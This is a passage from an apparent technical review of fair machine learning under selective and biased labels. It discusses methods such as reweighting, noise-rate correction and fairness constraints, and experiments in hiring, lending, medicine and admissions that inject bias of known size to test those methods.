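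The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. The people selected by strict screeners did no better afterwards than those selected by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners weren't picking up useful information missing from the data. This makes sense, because the screeners mostly saw the same résumés as the model and didn't meet the applicants. The fall to 4.2 percent shows that training on outcomes among selected people doesn't reliably help under-represented groups. It doesn't prove that the model inherited a bias from the screeners, because the study didn't measure how biased they were.

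Rambachan and Roth also leave aside the problem of small samples. A biased manager may hire so few people from a group that the model's estimate for them depends mostly on luck. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows how this can do lasting damage even when nobody is prejudiced. If a firm happens to underestimate a minority group, it hires few people from that group, so it gets little evidence of its mistake. An overestimate is easier to correct, because the firm hires more people from the group and sees how they perform. Li and colleagues' second model addressed this by raising the scores of applicants whose prospects were more uncertain, which would have increased the Black and Hispanic share of interviews to 24.3 percent.

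Recent medical research provides better evidence that unrecorded information can make a model's predictions less accurate, although it doesn't compare social groups. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) tested three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained them on emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test, to predict which of them would then need a stent or bypass surgery. Among those patients, the models had AUCs of 74 to 77 percent. When the researchers used the same models to predict which patients without the test would have a major cardiac event or die within 30 days, the AUCs were only 38 to 48 percent, which is worse than guessing.

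The explanation is much like the one for the hiring example. Doctors rarely send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for an invasive test unless something else alarms them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. The patients with normal-looking ECGs who do get tested are therefore often seriously ill. A model given only the ECG learns to associate normal-looking ECGs with disease, which is wrong for the much larger number of untested patients.

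The change in outcome might explain part of the drop, since needing a stent is not the same as having a cardiac event. But the researchers also used data on patients from a Chinese hospital to train models to detect types of heart attack that usually show up on an ECG. These models had AUCs of 68 to 71 percent for cardiac events among the same untested patients, so the change in outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

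The effect of this kind of selection on the gap between groups varies. In the New York bail data, for instance, Arnold and colleagues found that correcting for the selection made a model more accurate but barely changed the racial gap in its scores.

### Checking fairness only among people who were selected

Firms often try to make a model fair by equalizing its error rates across groups. With selective labels, they can calculate these rates only for the people they selected. Kallus and Zhou (2018) showed in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that the adjusted model can then continue the discrimination in past decisions.

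Suppose that applicants are scored, and that the scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The firm used to hire people from group A with scores of at least 0.5 and people from group B with scores of at least 0.7. It now wants a rule that accepts 80 percent of qualified people in each group. Using only its own employees to set the cutoffs, it chooses 0.6 for A and 0.76 for B. Among all qualified applicants, however, this rule accepts 40 percent of group A and only 24 percent of group B.

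Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in the stop-and-frisk data. They built a model to choose whom to search for weapons and adjusted it to target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group in the police data. When they reweighted the data to resemble the city's population, the figure was still 11 percent for white people but 14 percent for Black people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people.

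This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth, because the two papers make different assumptions about the same data. Kallus and Zhou gave their model the officers' stated reasons, which Rambachan and Roth withheld, and assumed that nothing else relevant was missing. Under that assumption, selection doesn't distort the predicted risk for a person with given recorded facts, but it changes the mix of people in the data, and therefore the error rates that a firm or a police force calculates from them. Both assumptions are hard to check because nobody knows what officers would have found on the people they didn't search.

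Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, extended this warning to systems that keep making decisions over time. They proved for three common measures of fairness that having no gap between groups among accepted people does not guarantee having no gap in the whole population. One of these measures is the share of qualified people whom the system accepts. Among accepted people, that share is always 100 percent for both groups, so checking it there cannot reveal a gap.

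Retraining on newly accepted people can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example that amounts to a lender with two types of applicants, one making up 90 percent of the total and the other 10 percent. All of them would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter, and raising the score of one type lowers the score of the other. If the model initially favours the smaller type even slightly, the lender lends only to that type. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining moves the parameter as far in their favour as it will go. With complete data, the lender would have treated both types equally. A more flexible model might avoid this result, but it would still have no repayment records for 90 percent of applicants. Rambachan and Roth's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the decision-maker selects at least some people with every combination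 of recorded facts.

A firm can sometimes show that its model is flawed without knowing how the rejected people would have done. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the rate of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference between groups in how often the model selects people. Their test can show that a better model exists whatever the missing outcomes are. When it does, they can construct a model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. To calculate exactly how much accuracy a firm would have to give up for more fairness, they must also assume that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. A manager who makes good use of unrecorded information, as in Rambachan and Roth's theory, violates that assumption.

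## Correcting biased labels without seeing the true ones

Unlike selective labels, decision labels exist for every applicant, but nobody knows which ones are wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct these labels by calculation alone. Each method has to assume something about the bias, because biased and fair judges can produce the same labels.

Consider a lender with equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B, where half of each group has a steady income. Its loan officers approved 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B:

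| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 90 percent | 60 percent |
| No steady income | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| All applicants | 60 percent | 40 percent |

Two different explanations would produce exactly this table. The officers may have been biased, judging group A correctly but turning down one in three of the creditworthy applicants from group B, when the groups were in fact equally creditworthy. That would lower B's approvals from 90 to 60 percent among people with a steady income, and from 30 to 20 percent among the rest. Or the officers may have judged everyone correctly, and fewer members of group B were creditworthy, for example because of debts that the officers saw but the database doesn't record.

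Even a lender who is sure that the groups are equally creditworthy can't tell how creditworthy they are. The true share of creditworthy applicants could be 40 percent in both groups, if the officers judged group B correctly and approved some people in group A whom they should have rejected. Jiang and Nachum (2020) point out in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that it is impossible to learn the true labels from the biased ones without a further assumption.

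### Reweighting the examples

Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal approval rates for all groups. They also assume that the biased labels violate it by a certain amount but otherwise stay as close as possible to the true ones. They have in mind a judge who tries to be accurate but is biased, perhaps unconsciously.

To make this precise, let y_true(x) be the probability that a person with recorded facts x deserves approval, and y_bias(x) the probability that such a person gets it. The biased labels are the solution ŷ to this problem:

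minimise E[KL(ŷ(x) ‖ y_true(x))] subject to E[Σ ŷ(y | x) c(x, y)] = ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The function c expresses the fairness condition, and ε is the size of the violation. For equal approval rates, c is chosen so that the second expectation is the group's approval rate minus the overall rate. The solution has a simple form:

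y_bias(y | x) ∝ y_true(y | x) × exp(−λ c(x, y)),

where λ is a number that depends on how strong the bias is. This means that the bias multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor for everyone in a group. (The odds are the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection, so 60 percent corresponds to odds of 1.5.) To undo the bias, a developer multiplies the odds back by giving the group's approvals more weight in training and its rejections less. The labels themselves stay as they are, which Jiang and Nachum see as a legal advantage, since changing them could count as training on falsified data.

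Nobody knows λ in advance, so the method searches for it. It starts with λ at zero, trains a model, and measures how far the group's predicted approval rate falls short of the overall rate. It then raises λ in proportion to the shortfall, weights the group's approvals by e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its rejections by 1 / (1 + e^λ), and trains again. Jiang and Nachum repeated this 100 times in their experiments.

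In the loan example, the first model predicts approval for 40 percent of group B and 50 percent of all applicants. The shortfall is 0.1, so with a step size of 1, λ becomes 0.1. The weights are then about 0.525 for B's approvals and 0.475 for its rejections, and B's predicted approval rate rises to 42 percent. The process continues until B reaches A's 60 percent, when the weights are 8/11 for approvals and 3/11 for rejections. Among 100 members of B with a steady income, the 60 approvals have a total weight of 43.6 and the 40 rejections have 10.9, so the model predicts an approval rate of 80 percent. For those without a steady income, it predicts 40 percent.

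This calculation treats only group B as a protected group. If the developer lists both groups, the method also lowers A's odds, and the two rates meet at about 52 percent. If the developer lists only A, the rates meet at 40 percent. The labels can't reveal whether the officers were too harsh on B or too lenient towards A, so what the method assumes about this depends on which groups the developer lists.

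The answer of 80 and 40 percent has the right average, but it is also wrong under the first explanation of the table, where the true figures are 90 and 30. If the lender approved only applicants with a predicted chance above 85 percent, it would still approve everyone in A with a steady income and nobody in B. The error arises because the method multiplies the odds of approval by a constant, while officers who reject creditworthy people at random multiply the probability by a constant. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that random changes to the labels always relate the recorded probabilities to the true ones by a straight line within each group. Odds change by a constant factor when people are missing from the data at a rate that depends on their group and true label. Jiang and Nachum's weights for equal approval rates would therefore suit missing data of that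 kind better than random mislabelling.

Under the second explanation, the lender needs no correction, but the method makes the same one. It raises B's figures from the correct 60 and 20 percent to 80 and 40, and the lender makes loans it shouldn't.

Jiang and Nachum prove that a sufficiently flexible model approaches the true probabilities as the data grow, provided their assumption holds and the developer has the correct λ. The guarantee is weak when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error bound takes about 17 million times as much data, although the guarantee improves if the inputs are closely related.

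They tested the method on five public data sets that fairness researchers often use, with four fairness conditions on each. In 15 of these 20 comparisons, it came closer to satisfying the condition than any of the alternatives. But they measured accuracy against the recorded labels. On a data set about incomes, the error rose from 14.2 to 16.5 percent when they required equal rates. If the recorded labels are biased, the true accuracy may have fallen, stayed the same or even risen. The tests show that the method satisfies the condition it aims for, but they provide little evidence of whether it recovers the true labels.

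Jiang and Nachum tested their method against true labels only once, on pictures of handwritten digits. They relabelled a random 20 percent of the training pictures as 2. A model trained on these labels without correction classified 88.2 percent of new pictures correctly. Reweighting raised this to 97.0 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for the best alternative and 97.9 percent for a model trained on the true labels. The method assumes a different form of bias, so it can tolerate some error in that assumption, at least where the right answer is usually obvious from the picture. But Jiang and Nachum also gave the method the true proportion of 2s, which was 10 percent. A lender would need the equivalent figure for creditworthiness, which it doesn't know.

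### Correcting for known error rates

In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) instead assume that labels flip at random, at rates that depend only on a person's group and true label. Their "noise" includes what this reference calls bias, since the rates can differ between groups. For a given group, let a be the share of creditworthy applicants whom the officers reject, and b the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom they approve.

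A model learns by reducing its loss, which is a penalty for predictions that disagree with the labels. Let L₁ be the penalty if the right answer is approval and L₀ the penalty if it is rejection. The method replaces the usual penalties with these:

- for a recorded approval, [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀] / (1 − a − b)
- for a recorded rejection, [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁] / (1 − a − b)

These formulas make the average penalty over the random flips equal to the penalty the true label would have given. They require a + b to be less than 1, so that the labels are better than random guesses.

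Under the first explanation of the loan table, a is one-third and b is zero for group B. A recorded rejection then keeps its usual penalty, and a recorded approval counts as 1.5 approvals minus half a rejection. For 100 members of B with a steady income, the 60 approvals become 90 and the 40 rejections become 10, so the model learns the correct approval rate of 90 percent. The same calculation gives 30 percent for members without a steady income.

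| Group B | Steady income | No steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded approvals | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| After reweighting, with only B listed | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| After correction with a = 1/3, b = 0 | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| Truth if the officers rejected a third of creditworthy applicants | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| Truth if the officers made no mistakes | 60 percent | 20 percent |

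This works only if the rates are right. With a = 1/5, the correction would reach just 75 and 25 percent, and if the officers had made no mistakes, any correction would introduce an error. The labels narrow the range of possible rates but don't determine them. If b is zero, every value of a from zero to 40 percent fits the table, and a higher value would require more than 100 percent of the group B applicants with a steady income to be creditworthy.

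Wang and colleagues estimate the rates with a technique called confident learning, which first trains a model on the recorded labels. It then counts a label as a mistake if the model's predicted chance of the opposite label is at least as high as the average for people in the same group who have that opposite label. In group B of the loan example, the predicted chance of approval averages 50 percent among approved applicants. It is 60 percent for everyone in B with a steady income, so the technique counts all of them as creditworthy and the 40 percent whom the officers rejected as mistakes. By the same rule, it estimates that officers wrongly approved 20 percent of B's uncreditworthy applicants. It even counts some labels in group A as mistakes, though the first two explanations include none there.

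A lender that used these estimates would conclude that everyone with a steady income is creditworthy and nobody else is. The technique in effect assumes that the recorded facts almost determine the true answer. That is reasonable for pictures of digits but not for loans or job applications, where much of the uncertainty would remain even if every label were correct. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran their method, with estimated rates, on the income data without adding any errors. Accuracy fell from 83.8 to 77.0 percent, and the largest gap between men's and women's error rates rose from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

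A safer source is a sample of people for whom the lender knows both the decision and the truth. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) shows how to use such a sample to detect bias in human labels, and notes that papers often mention possible label bias but rarely measure it. To estimate a rate of about one-third to within five percentage points, a lender would need only about 340 creditworthy members of group B, chosen at random. It is harder to find out which of the people the officers rejected are creditworthy.

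In their main tests, Wang and colleagues flipped labels at rates they chose and checked the results against the original labels. In the income data, they flipped between 15 and 55 percent of the labels, depending on sex and income. A model trained on these labels with an ordinary fairness constraint was 76.1 percent accurate, and its error rates differed by up to 8.4 points between men and women. With the correction and the true flip rates, accuracy was 81.2 percent and the gap was 1.5 points. With estimated flip rates, the gap was about as small, but accuracy was no better than without the correction. On a German credit data set with only 1,000 people, the correction widened the gap from 2.7 points to 11.8, probably because the formulas divide by 1 − a − b. That number was only 0.1 for men in this test, so the formulas magnified chance variation about tenfold.

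The tests also used an adjusted fairness constraint, and the formula behind it is wrong under the paper's own assumptions. Suppose half of all applicants are creditworthy, officers reject half of the creditworthy ones at random, and a model classifies every applicant correctly. The model approves 100 percent of creditworthy applicants, but the formula gives 67 percent. The corrected penalties don't depend on this formula, so the arithmetic in the loan example is still correct, but the test results reflect both the penalties and the constraint.

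### When a fairness constraint repairs the labels

A developer can also leave the labels and their weights unchanged and look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness condition. Blum and Stangl (2019) showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this constraint, which people usually expect to reduce accuracy, can improve accuracy on the true labels when the training labels are biased, because accuracy on biased labels is the wrong thing to maximise.

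They study a condition called equal opportunity. It requires the model to approve the same share of deserving people in each group, and the developer checks it on the people whom the officers approved. In their setting, the best possible yes-or-no rule approves the same fraction of each group. A person's true label differs from the rule's answer at random, with probability η in both groups. Officers judge group A correctly but reject each deserving member of group B with probability ν. If group B makes up a share r of the data, the most accurate model that satisfies the condition on the biased labels is the best rule for the true ones, given unlimited data, whenever

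(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

For example, let η be 0.1 and ν be 0.6. Of the people in group B whom the best rule would approve, 90 percent are deserving, but the officers approved only 36 percent. An unconstrained model will therefore reject everyone in B. Under equal opportunity, a model can do this only if it also rejects everyone in A. Among the applicants whom the best rule would approve, rejecting everyone instead raises the share of labels matched by 28 percentage points in B but lowers it by 80 points in A. It matches more labels overall only if B makes up more than about 74 percent of the data. If B is smaller, the constraint leads the developer to the best rule. When B is at most a quarter of the data and η is below one-third, this holds however often the officers reject deserving members of B, as long as they approve some.

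The repair works because the officers' only mistake in group B is to reject some deserving people at random. The people they approved are therefore a representative sample of B's deserving members, so a model's approval rate in this sample equals its approval rate among all of B's deserving members. Equalized odds, a stricter condition that also compares how often the model approves undeserving people, does not work. Even a perfect model would fail it, because approving the deserving people whom the officers rejected would count as a mistake.

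If officers also approve undeserving people in group B, equal opportunity has the same defect. A perfect model would turn those people down, so it would appear to approve too few of B's deserving applicants. Wang and colleagues tested this by flipping 30 percent of women's labels in the income data, in both directions. When they required equal opportunity, accuracy fell from 91.6 to 88.3 percent for women, and it fell more, from 80.4 to 73.0 percent, for men, whose labels were still correct.

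The constraint can also rule out the best rule when the groups really differ, even if every label is right. Suppose that η is 0.1 and the best rule approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. It then approves 93 percent of the deserving people in A but only 86 percent of those in B, which violates the constraint. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that groups may not be equal in all settings, but suggest that assuming equality is realistic for arrest data on certain crimes. Sharma (2023) extended the result to any data distribution in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, but the best rule must still satisfy the fairness condition and be robust in a technical sense.

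Blum and Stangl also found a case where equal opportunity can succeed and a simple form of reweighting fails. Suppose group B has 100 deserving and 300 undeserving members. The data omit 200 of the undeserving, and the officers reject half of the deserving, which leaves 50 approvals and 150 rejections. A quarter of the labels are approvals, which is the correct share, so a developer who reweights group B to match group A's share will change nothing, even though half of the deserving people have the wrong label.

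### Newer methods and how to test them

More recent methods make these assumptions easier to state and change, but still depend on them. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) lets a developer describe the suspected bias in a short program. In the loan example, a neural network might give a member of group B with a steady income a 0.9 probability of being creditworthy. The program would contain the rule that officers reject a third of creditworthy people in B, which would turn 0.9 into a predicted approval rate of 0.6. Training adjusts the network until these predicted rates match the recorded approvals. The lender then drops the rule and uses the network's own predictions.

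The developer can combine several kinds of bias in one program, or allow for a real difference between the groups. But Adriaensen and colleagues warn against learning the error rates and the network together, because different answers can then fit the labels equally well. For example, a 0.9 probability of being creditworthy, with a third of good applicants rejected, fits the labels exactly as well as a 0.6 probability with no mistakes. They recommend using background knowledge or a small sample with both biased and true labels to set the error rates. In simulations where the true bias rate was 0.3, their model was most accurate when they gave it that rate, and small errors in the rate did little harm.

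Other researchers try to find the individual labels that are wrong. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for them by estimating how each training example affects the model, and tests the method by flipping labels on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. This can work when the image shows that the label is wrong. In the loan table, the officers rejected 40 of every 100 people in group B with a steady income. Under the first explanation, 30 of them were creditworthy and 10 were not, but all 40 have identical entries in the database, so no analysis of those entries can separate the 30 from the 10.

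Adriaensen and colleagues also ran one of the few tests with both human bias and known outcomes, using data on 856 students and their exam results. Other researchers had primed people to be biased against male students, then asked them to predict from each student's details whether the student would pass. Adriaensen and colleagues trained on these predictions and assumed they knew the error rates. Their method predicted the real exam results better than the other corrections they tried, but less well than a model trained on the real results. They think the remaining gap probably comes from biases their program left out.

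When they scored the same models against the biased predictions, the other corrections appeared to do better. A developer without the exam results would therefore have chosen a worse model. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) found that when developers use biased labels to decide what data to collect next, the additional labels can make the bias worse, and comparing the model's error rates can lead developers to misidentify the disadvantaged group.

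## Experiments that start from a bias of known size

A developer who corrects biased labels usually can't check the result, because the true labels are missing. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the bias themselves. They treat a set of labels as correct, alter them to disadvantage one group, train a model on the altered labels and compare its predictions with the original labels.

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, did this with the results of school pupils and of students taking online university courses. They lowered the scores of boys or men with this formula:

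biased score = original score − β × (half the range of the scores) + random noise.

If marks run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.3, each boy loses three marks on average. With a pass mark of 10, a boy who earned 12 will probably fail. The researchers increased β step by step and trained models on the resulting pass-or-fail labels.

The choice of test labels can change which model looks more accurate. Suppose that 80 of 100 boys deserve to pass, and that the biased labels pass only 60 of those 80. A model that copies the biased labels is 100 percent accurate by those labels and 80 percent accurate by the original ones. A model that passes exactly the 80 deserving boys is 80 percent accurate by the biased labels and 100 percent accurate by the originals. Someone who had only the biased labels would conclude that treating boys fairly lowers accuracy by 20 points.

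Legast and colleagues found this kind of distortion with three types of model and eight remedies. Accuracy and every other measure that compares predictions with labels changed when they switched from the original to the biased labels. The gap in pass rates between the sexes did not change, because it depends only on the predictions. The supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared when they tested against the original labels.

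*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* changed a set share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Changing a fifth of them was enough to make models noticeably less fair, and label bias did considerably more harm than underrepresenting the group in the data.

### The admissions experiment

Isley and colleagues added a bias to the scores of 1,112 people who applied to their master's programme for 2025–2026. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, and most got between 10 and 17.

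The researchers treated these scores as the truth. For each applicant, they drew a random number from a bell curve with mean b and standard deviation 1, then added it to a man's score or subtracted it from a woman's. This shifted the average gap between men and women by 2b in men's favor. They raised b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest shift was five points.

They then fitted a linear model to the altered scores, using text embeddings of the documents and some structured data but not gender. The embeddings still revealed gender almost perfectly, with the AUC of 99.6 percent mentioned earlier.

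The group signal, which is the quantity that matters in the formula for a model's bias, was 0.912. The model should therefore pick up about 91 percent of the added gap, on top of the 0.67 points by which it favoured women at the start. The measured bias matched this prediction almost perfectly. For four values of b, the formula gives:

| b | Added gap in favour of men | Model's gap in the paired test |
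|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 points in favour of women |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 0.24 points in favour of men |
| 1 | 2 points | 1.15 points in favour of men |
| 2.5 | 5 points | 3.89 points in favour of men |

When b is about 0.37, the added bias cancels the model's initial preference for women. An auditor using the paired test would then find no bias, even though the model was trained on scores tilted against women by more than 0.7 points.

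Isley and colleagues next supposed that the programme admits the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, about 222 people. As b rose, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, reaching almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because men took the places of better qualified women.

This result doesn't show that the model made the bias worse, because Isley and colleagues compared the model's choices with those the true scores would have produced, not the biased scores. A five-point gap is very large on this scale. If men and women are equal in number and merit, and true scores have a standard deviation of about two points, the biased scores alone would leave women with only one or two percent of the places. So at the highest setting, the model could hardly have been more biased than the scores it copied. With a smaller bias, the selection-bar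 effect described earlier could widen the gap in admissions more.

### Four remedies

Isley and colleagues considered four ways to stop the model from learning the bias. One, called orthogonalization, transforms the inputs so that they are statistically independent of gender. If this works completely, the model can't link the deduction to women. But it also can't reflect any real difference between the groups, so the share of women among those admitted must equal their share among applicants. If women made up half of the applicants but 60 percent of the strongest fifth, they would still get only half of the places. Isley and colleagues therefore rejected the method on theoretical grounds, without testing it in the experiment. They also warned that it might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

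Another remedy is redaction, but a model could still predict gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 81.2 percent. The researchers had used language models to mark cues to gender, and had told them not to mark professions or interests, such as nursing, engineering and ballet. This was reasonable, since what people have studied or worked on can bear on their merit, but it left the prediction model with many clues.

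The researchers also tried averaging, which they call marginalization. The model scores a male and a female version of each file, and the applicant gets a weighted average of the two scores. If a file scores 14 as a man's and 13 as a woman's, equal weights give the applicant 13.5 either way. Like redaction, this method is guaranteed to pass the paired test.

Averaging generally did better than the alternatives, except for the rubric. This is probably because a model trained on complete files learns to link most of the deduction to obvious cues such as names and pronouns, and averaging cancels out their effect. A model trained on redacted files has to link the deduction to subtler cues, which stay in the file.

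However, averaging removes every effect of the obvious cues, including effects that made the predictions more accurate. For instance, the model's initial preference for women apparently made up for merits missing from the embeddings. Averaging with equal weights lowers each woman's predicted score by about a third of a point and raises each man's by the same amount. Judging by the original scores, this is unfair to the women, who deserved the higher predictions.

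Finally, Isley and colleagues built a rubric with the programme's admissions staff. It lists 396 things that the staff consider important:

- 335 items on academic record, such as grades in particular courses
- 39 on letters of recommendation, such as how strongly the writer endorses the applicant
- 14 on the quality of the essays
- 8 on work history

A language model scored every application on each item, and the prediction model used only these scores. The prediction model showed almost no bias in the paired test. At every level of b, the group it admitted was the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. The people it admitted also had better grades and test results.

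The experiment favours the rubric in two ways. First, the added bias depended only on gender and chance, and the rubric leaves gender out. A real panel might undervalue something that women do more often, as in the earlier example of public service, and a model using the rubric could learn to do the same. Second, the staff who helped write the rubric work for the programme whose scores served as the truth. Suppose the officers give too much credit for unpaid internships, which richer applicants can more easily afford. The rubric would probably include internships, and the excess credit would count as accuracy.

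The original scores may contain other biases too. Those biases could change the ranking of the remedies, because the researchers used the original scores to decide which group of admitted students was best. The finding that the model picks up 91 percent of an added gap doesn't depend on whether the original scores were fair, because it concerns only the change as b rises.

### Why more information made the predictions worse

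Isley and colleagues also trained a model on the rubric and the embeddings together. It predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone did, but it predicted the original scores worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a formula that shows when this happens. It is more general than their rule about signs, described earlier.

Let Y be the truth and Y′ the biased label. Let X be the inputs that a simple model uses and Z the extra inputs that a larger model adds. Both models predict Y′ as well as their inputs allow. Then the larger model's mean squared error on the truth, minus the simple model's, is

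E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)],

where Ŷ is the larger model's prediction. The first two terms together are the improvement in predicting the biased label, which is never negative. The last term measures how well the larger model's predictions follow the truth among people who look the same to the simple model. The extra inputs help only if this covariance is more than half of the improvement on the biased label. If it is zero, the error on the truth rises by exactly as much as the error on the label falls. If it is negative, the extra inputs do even more damage.

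For example, suppose that the rubric captures merit perfectly, that men and women are equally numerous and equally good, and that b is 1. A model that sees only the rubric gives everyone their true score. If it can also see gender, it adds a point for men and subtracts one for women:

| Inputs | Mean squared error on the biased scores | Mean squared error on the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 2 | 0 |
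| Rubric and gender | 1 | 1 |

Gender explains half of the error in the biased scores and adds no information about merit beyond what the rubric covers. The other half is the random part of the added bias, which no input can predict. The real rubric was less complete than this, but the admissions officers based their scores almost entirely on things it covered. Once the model had the rubric, the embeddings mostly helped it predict the bias.

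Zanger-Tishler and colleagues combined real labels with a simulated truth. They used data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county, and the label was whether the police arrested the person again. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated this at random, with probabilities that depended on age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They varied how much the area affected simulated reoffending and compared a model that used the area with one that didn't.

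The model that left out the area predicted simulated crime better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Including the area helped when people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data were identical in all these cases, so no one could tell from them which model was better.

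The same researchers also had data on patients' later medical costs and later health. They trained two models to predict costs, which are a biased measure of need because white patients tend to get more care than equally sick Black patients. One model used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic facts. The other used only the 128 that described current health. For any number of places in a care programme, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

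### From people to a model and back to people

In an admissions office or a bank, people may see a model's output and adjust their own judgments to it. Glickman and Sharot tested this with the face experiment described earlier, in which people called 53 percent of the sets of faces sad and a network trained on their answers called 65 percent sad. The table compares the accuracy of that network with the accuracy of versions trained on correct or artificially tilted labels:

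| Labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the network | Network's tilt towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 percent | 96 percent | 1 point |
| Correct, with a 3-point tilt added | 97 percent | 94 percent | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63 percent | 66 percent | 15 points |
| Random, with a 3-point tilt added | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 points |

The network trained on people's answers was slightly more accurate than those people but about five times as biased. An organisation that checked only the network's accuracy would see an improvement and miss the increase in bias.

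Fifty new participants then worked with this network. They first judged 150 sets of faces alone. They started with a small bias towards "sad", but it soon disappeared, and they called 49.9 percent of the 150 sets sad overall. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set shifted towards "sad", from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with the network to 61.4 percent in the last.

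Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with humans in place of the network to test whether people would have the same effect on each other. A second group of people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They called 54.8 percent of the new sets sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53 percent. When new participants worked with the second group's answers, their own judgments did not shift significantly.

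The network's answers were more biased than the second group's, and people also gave more weight to answers they believed came from a computer. Participants changed their answer 33 percent of the time when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11 percent when another person did. In two other versions of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, or that a person's answers came from an AI. Participants became more biased in both, but less so than when they knowingly worked with the network.

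In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an algorithm that always gave the correct figure, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated the figure by about 25 percentage points made participants' estimates drift upwards. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from the two.

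Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow as people and models learn from each other. Their face experiment covers one round of this cycle, since they did not train a second network on the new participants' answers. A second network would likely have been even more biased, because its labels would have had a larger tilt and probably about as much noise. But the participants received no feedback about the right answers, whereas a loan officer, for example, eventually gets feedback on approved loans. The tilt also applied to all the faces and didn't favour a social group.

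### Simulated loans and real prejudice

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates the applicants as well as the bias. The program represents a loan application process in which various systemic biases affect two demographic groups. Each run produces an artificial dataset, on which the researchers train models to predict loan outcomes. They can then change a bias or apply a remedy and see how the model's use of each input changes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also generates artificial data to study one type of bias at a time.

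Full control removes any doubt about the truth, but it also lets researchers choose how the simulated bias works. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, warns that a remedy will look better than it is if its designer, who usually has a theory of how discrimination works, simulates the bias according to the same theory. For instance, the correction for known error rates described earlier would do very well in a simulation that flips labels at random at known rates. Lenders also objects that many experiments change labels based only on group membership, whereas real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics.

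In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) sought more realistic labels by collecting biased judgments from real people about 856 students whose exam results were already known. Adriaensen and colleagues later used this dataset. Lenders and Calders treated the exam result as the fair label because every student had taken the exam, whereas rejected job applicants never get a chance to prove themselves. They expected people to underestimate boys, who have a reputation for being lazier and less mature at school.

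Lenders describes a pilot study in which participants predicted grades for eight students, with some participants seeing the same profiles with the sexes swapped. For some profiles, participants predicted lower grades when the student was presented as a boy. In the main study, 107 participants each received profiles of four boys and four girls, with eight facts about each student, such as study time and alcohol consumption. They ranked the eight students and predicted their grades. Only some participants had first seen examples or statistics suggesting that boys do worse.

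The researchers used the rankings to label the bottom two students in each group of eight as fails and the top two as passes. Among students who had really passed, the labels marked 30 percent of the boys and 15 percent of the girls as fails. Among those who had really failed, the labels marked 9 percent of the boys and 25 percent of the girls as passes. Weighting these two differences with the formula used for bail decisions shows that the labels favour girls by about 16 percentage points over boys with the same result. The researchers also made a second set of labels, which marked students as passes if their predicted grade was at least 10. The same calculation gives about 14 points for this set.

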